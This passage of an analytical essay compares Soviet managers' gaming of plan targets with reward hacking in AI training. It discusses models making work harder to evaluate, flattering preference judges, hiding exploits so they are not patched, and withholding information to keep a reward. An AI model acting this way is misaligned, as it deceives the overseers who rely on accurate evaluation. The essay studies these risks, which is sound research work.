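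Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that beyond some level of capability an agent will start trying to make its work harder to evaluate. More capable models could then serve their developers less well unless evaluation improved too. Soviet managers withheld cost records and won over inspectors without unusual intelligence, which suggests that opportunity matters as well as capability.

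The Soviet case offers little guidance on agents that are more capable than their overseers. Managers knew more about their own factories, but planners were equally intelligent and could call on the police. Economic theory has a similar gap. Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that fears of catastrophic betrayal by AI do not fit the large literature on how agents fail their employers. Stuart Armstrong answers in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that Hanson's argument assumes institutions or rivals will restrain AI agents.

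*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) reports a search of that literature that found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the employer. Most models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so they can't represent an exploit the employer didn't foresee. Hanson replied that critics can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for that view. The shortage of relevant models is a reason for uncertainty, but it isn't evidence that AI agents will behave worse.

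### Norms and repeated dealings

Suppose a worker earns money for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. She walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention it. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the worker expects to pay for the damage, lose her good name or feel ashamed if she breaks the vase, so her real contract includes terms that nobody wrote down. They want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to assign those actions negative value.

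Norms can also support gaming, as they did in the Soviet Union. Local officials often helped a manager conceal a missed target, because they too wanted the plan to succeed. Repeated dealings also failed to protect customers, because it was risky to complain about a supplier they would have to deal with again.

A language model learns about human norms from the text it trains on, and character training can strengthen their influence. Repeated dealings have only a weak counterpart in AI training, because in most training one attempt has no consequences for the next. Users can abandon a model that lets them down, but their leaving affects the model only if its developer uses that information in training. A grader that predicted a community's disapproval would also be a proxy, and a model could learn to make bad conduct look acceptable to it.

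### Is there a ratchet in training?

The SocioHack simulations give extra reward for each record score, so the target rises with success, much as Soviet plan targets did. A manager in this position would hold back improvements and release them one at a time.

The training algorithm gives the model no incentive to hold back. It reinforces each plan according to that plan's own reward, and making later records harder to set does not reduce that reward. Some of the long runs reached their best score almost at once, which is the opposite of holding back. Likewise, when developers move a model to harder tasks after it succeeds, the usual algorithms do not reduce the reward for the earlier success.

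A ratchet effect could appear if one long task included several revisions of the target, so that early results affected later rewards within the same attempt. It could also appear if a model had goals that extended beyond the current attempt. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep the existing one. A model with longer-term goals might also use an exploit sparingly so that nobody noticed and patched it.

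### Which AI tasks resemble the stable cases?

Soviet targets held up best when the checker served the user and could examine what mattered, and when the user could afford to reject bad work. AI tasks differ widely on these conditions:

| Condition | Mathematics with a proof checker | Code with held-out tests | Advice judged by preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker is independent of the agent | Yes, if the model cannot alter the checker | Yes, while the tests stay hidden and out of reach | Only partly, because the answer can influence the judge |
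| The checker can examine what matters | Every step of the proof | Behaviour on a sample of inputs | How good the answer seems, rarely what follows from it |
| There are few ways to cut corners unseen | Yes | Fewer in small programs than in large ones | No |
| The user can afford to reject bad work | Yes | Usually | Yes, but may not recognise it |
| Closest Soviet case | Interchangeable parts that either fit or do not | Army inspectors testing guns | Army inspectors checking costs from the factory's books |

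Mathematics comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification could in principle cover every attribute of the work, and their result would not apply if it did. Someone must still check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because a model could prove an easier theorem with a similar name. Proof-checking software also cannot test whether a proof is illuminating or a theorem is worth having.

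Code checked by held-out tests is an intermediate case, because the tests miss copied solutions and faults that no test covers. Rejecting bad work is much easier for a developer than it was for the Soviet army, since a developer can discard a thousand attempts and lose little. But checking more attempts gives the tests more chances to pass a bad one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attempts at a hard problem are correct, and the tests wrongly pass one bad attempt in a thousand. About 10 bad attempts will then pass along with the 10 good ones, so about half of the accepted programs are wrong.

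Advice judged by preference meets the fewest conditions. The judge sees the answer at once, but its effects on the user's health or finances may take years to appear. Wang and Huang's two main examples of distortion are flattery and needless length, and both arise when answers are graded by preference. The Soviet comparison gives the most reason for concern about this kind of grading, and the least about tasks where a program can check a complete proof.

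### A mechanism and a warning, but no forecast

The Soviet record supports the claim that when pay depends on part of what matters, effort moves to that part, and a new indicator can move it again. It also suggests that success can be hard to measure. In *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, Harrison lists estimates of Soviet income per head in the late 1980s that range from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. Much of the disagreement was over how heavily to discount for poor quality, limited variety and shortages, which counts of output leave out.

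The distorted figures still contained some information. Official statisticians, the CIA and Khanin all found that growth had slowed since the 1960s, but they disagreed about by how much. For the early 1980s, the official rate was 3.5 percent a year, while Khanin's was below 1 percent. A developer with a gamed benchmark may also see that progress has slowed without knowing how much real progress remains. Harrison recommends measuring output separately from conditions such as consumer frustration instead of combining them into one number. For a coding model, this would mean reporting the pass rate alongside measures that nobody rewards.

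The Soviet record doesn't show how often patches fail, because planners made only a few major changes to the indicators, usually along with other reforms, and nobody counted how many factories gamed each one. Their patches also took years to show results, while a training run can produce a new exploit within days. Even SocioHack, which could count every loophole its models found, presents its results as evidence of a mechanism and not as a measure of real-world harm.
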